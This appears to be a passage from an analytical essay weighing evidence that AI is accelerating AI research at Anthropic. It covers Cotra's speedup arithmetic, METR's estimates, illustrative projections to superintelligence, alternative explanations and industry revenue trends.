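Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
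2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers' work has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it going takes more and more work. Cotra's guess for the speedup needed by autumn 2026 is about 10.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. A tenfold speedup, in Cotra's sense, would give every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which would achieve far more than hiring ten times as many people.

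In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup from AI at about 12 times, which Cotra finds striking. They voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, when staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup very unlikely. As a test, it asked whether the company would give up all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour.

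The tenfold figure is also sensitive to the assumed rise in the overall pace. If the pace has risen to 1.4 times its earlier rate instead of 2, and methods and computing used to contribute equally, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast. Researchers' work then has to speed up about 3.2 times, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The same calculation with a doubling gives 9. The difference between METR's figure for Anthropic and its figure for all developers' models therefore leads to an almost threefold difference in the estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

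The extrapolation to superintelligence assumes that the feedback loop continues past a doubling. Cotra says that naively projecting this compounding forward leads to superintelligence within a year. Nearly everything depends on how quickly the speedup grows. The following figures are invented, apart from the starting pace of 2, and the pace jumps at the end of each period:

| From now on, the pace | Progress in the first year, in years at the old pace | Time to make ten years' progress |
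|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 5 years |
| Doubles every six months | 3 | About 20 months |
| Doubles every three months | 7.5 | About 13 months |

Davidson and Houlden thought it would take roughly ten years to get from fully automated research to AI vastly better than people at everything, and Anthropic had not fully automated its research. Unless superintelligence is much closer than that, reaching it within a year requires the pace of progress to double more than once every three months. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025, so it doesn't show how often the pace would double, or even whether it was still rising at the end.

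For the compounding to continue, each new model has to add a larger speedup than the last, even as ideas get harder to find and chips for experiments remain limited. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against the most confident skeptics, though Anthropic redacted the details. A bottleneck could also go unnoticed at twice the old pace and appear only at ten times, as Amdahl's law allows.

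Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues, who moved their forecasts to 2027, calculate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. These projections all start from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

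### Other causes and other companies

METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Much of a research director's job is making open-ended choices, such as which line of research to abandon. If AI's rate of improvement had doubled only on work that a computer can grade, AI could still speed up coding and experiments a great deal. But the speedup would be less likely to keep compounding, because work that a computer can't grade would take up a growing share of everyone's time.

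Other explanations for the acceleration have little to do with AI doing research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have been larger than its predecessors, or that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests. METR's data on computing are strong evidence that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the whole acceleration, but they don't rule out tuning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A slow period before October 2025 would also make ordinary progress afterward look fast.

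The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models could mean that METR's main estimate is too high. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap between the two figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

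Evidence about the rest of the industry is less direct. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability, including its own index and METR's time horizons, and found that progress had sped up on three of them. The speedup seems to have begun with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new method produced a burst of progress without needing AI to do the research. A similar advance could explain part of Anthropic's good year.

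Revenue growth is another hint. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. The total grew faster largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing by about ten times a year, compared with three to four times for OpenAI.

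METR also tests models that anyone can use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, its researchers report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Tests of released models can show what AI is able to do for a researcher, but finding out how much faster OpenAI or Google is improving its unreleased models would take the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic.
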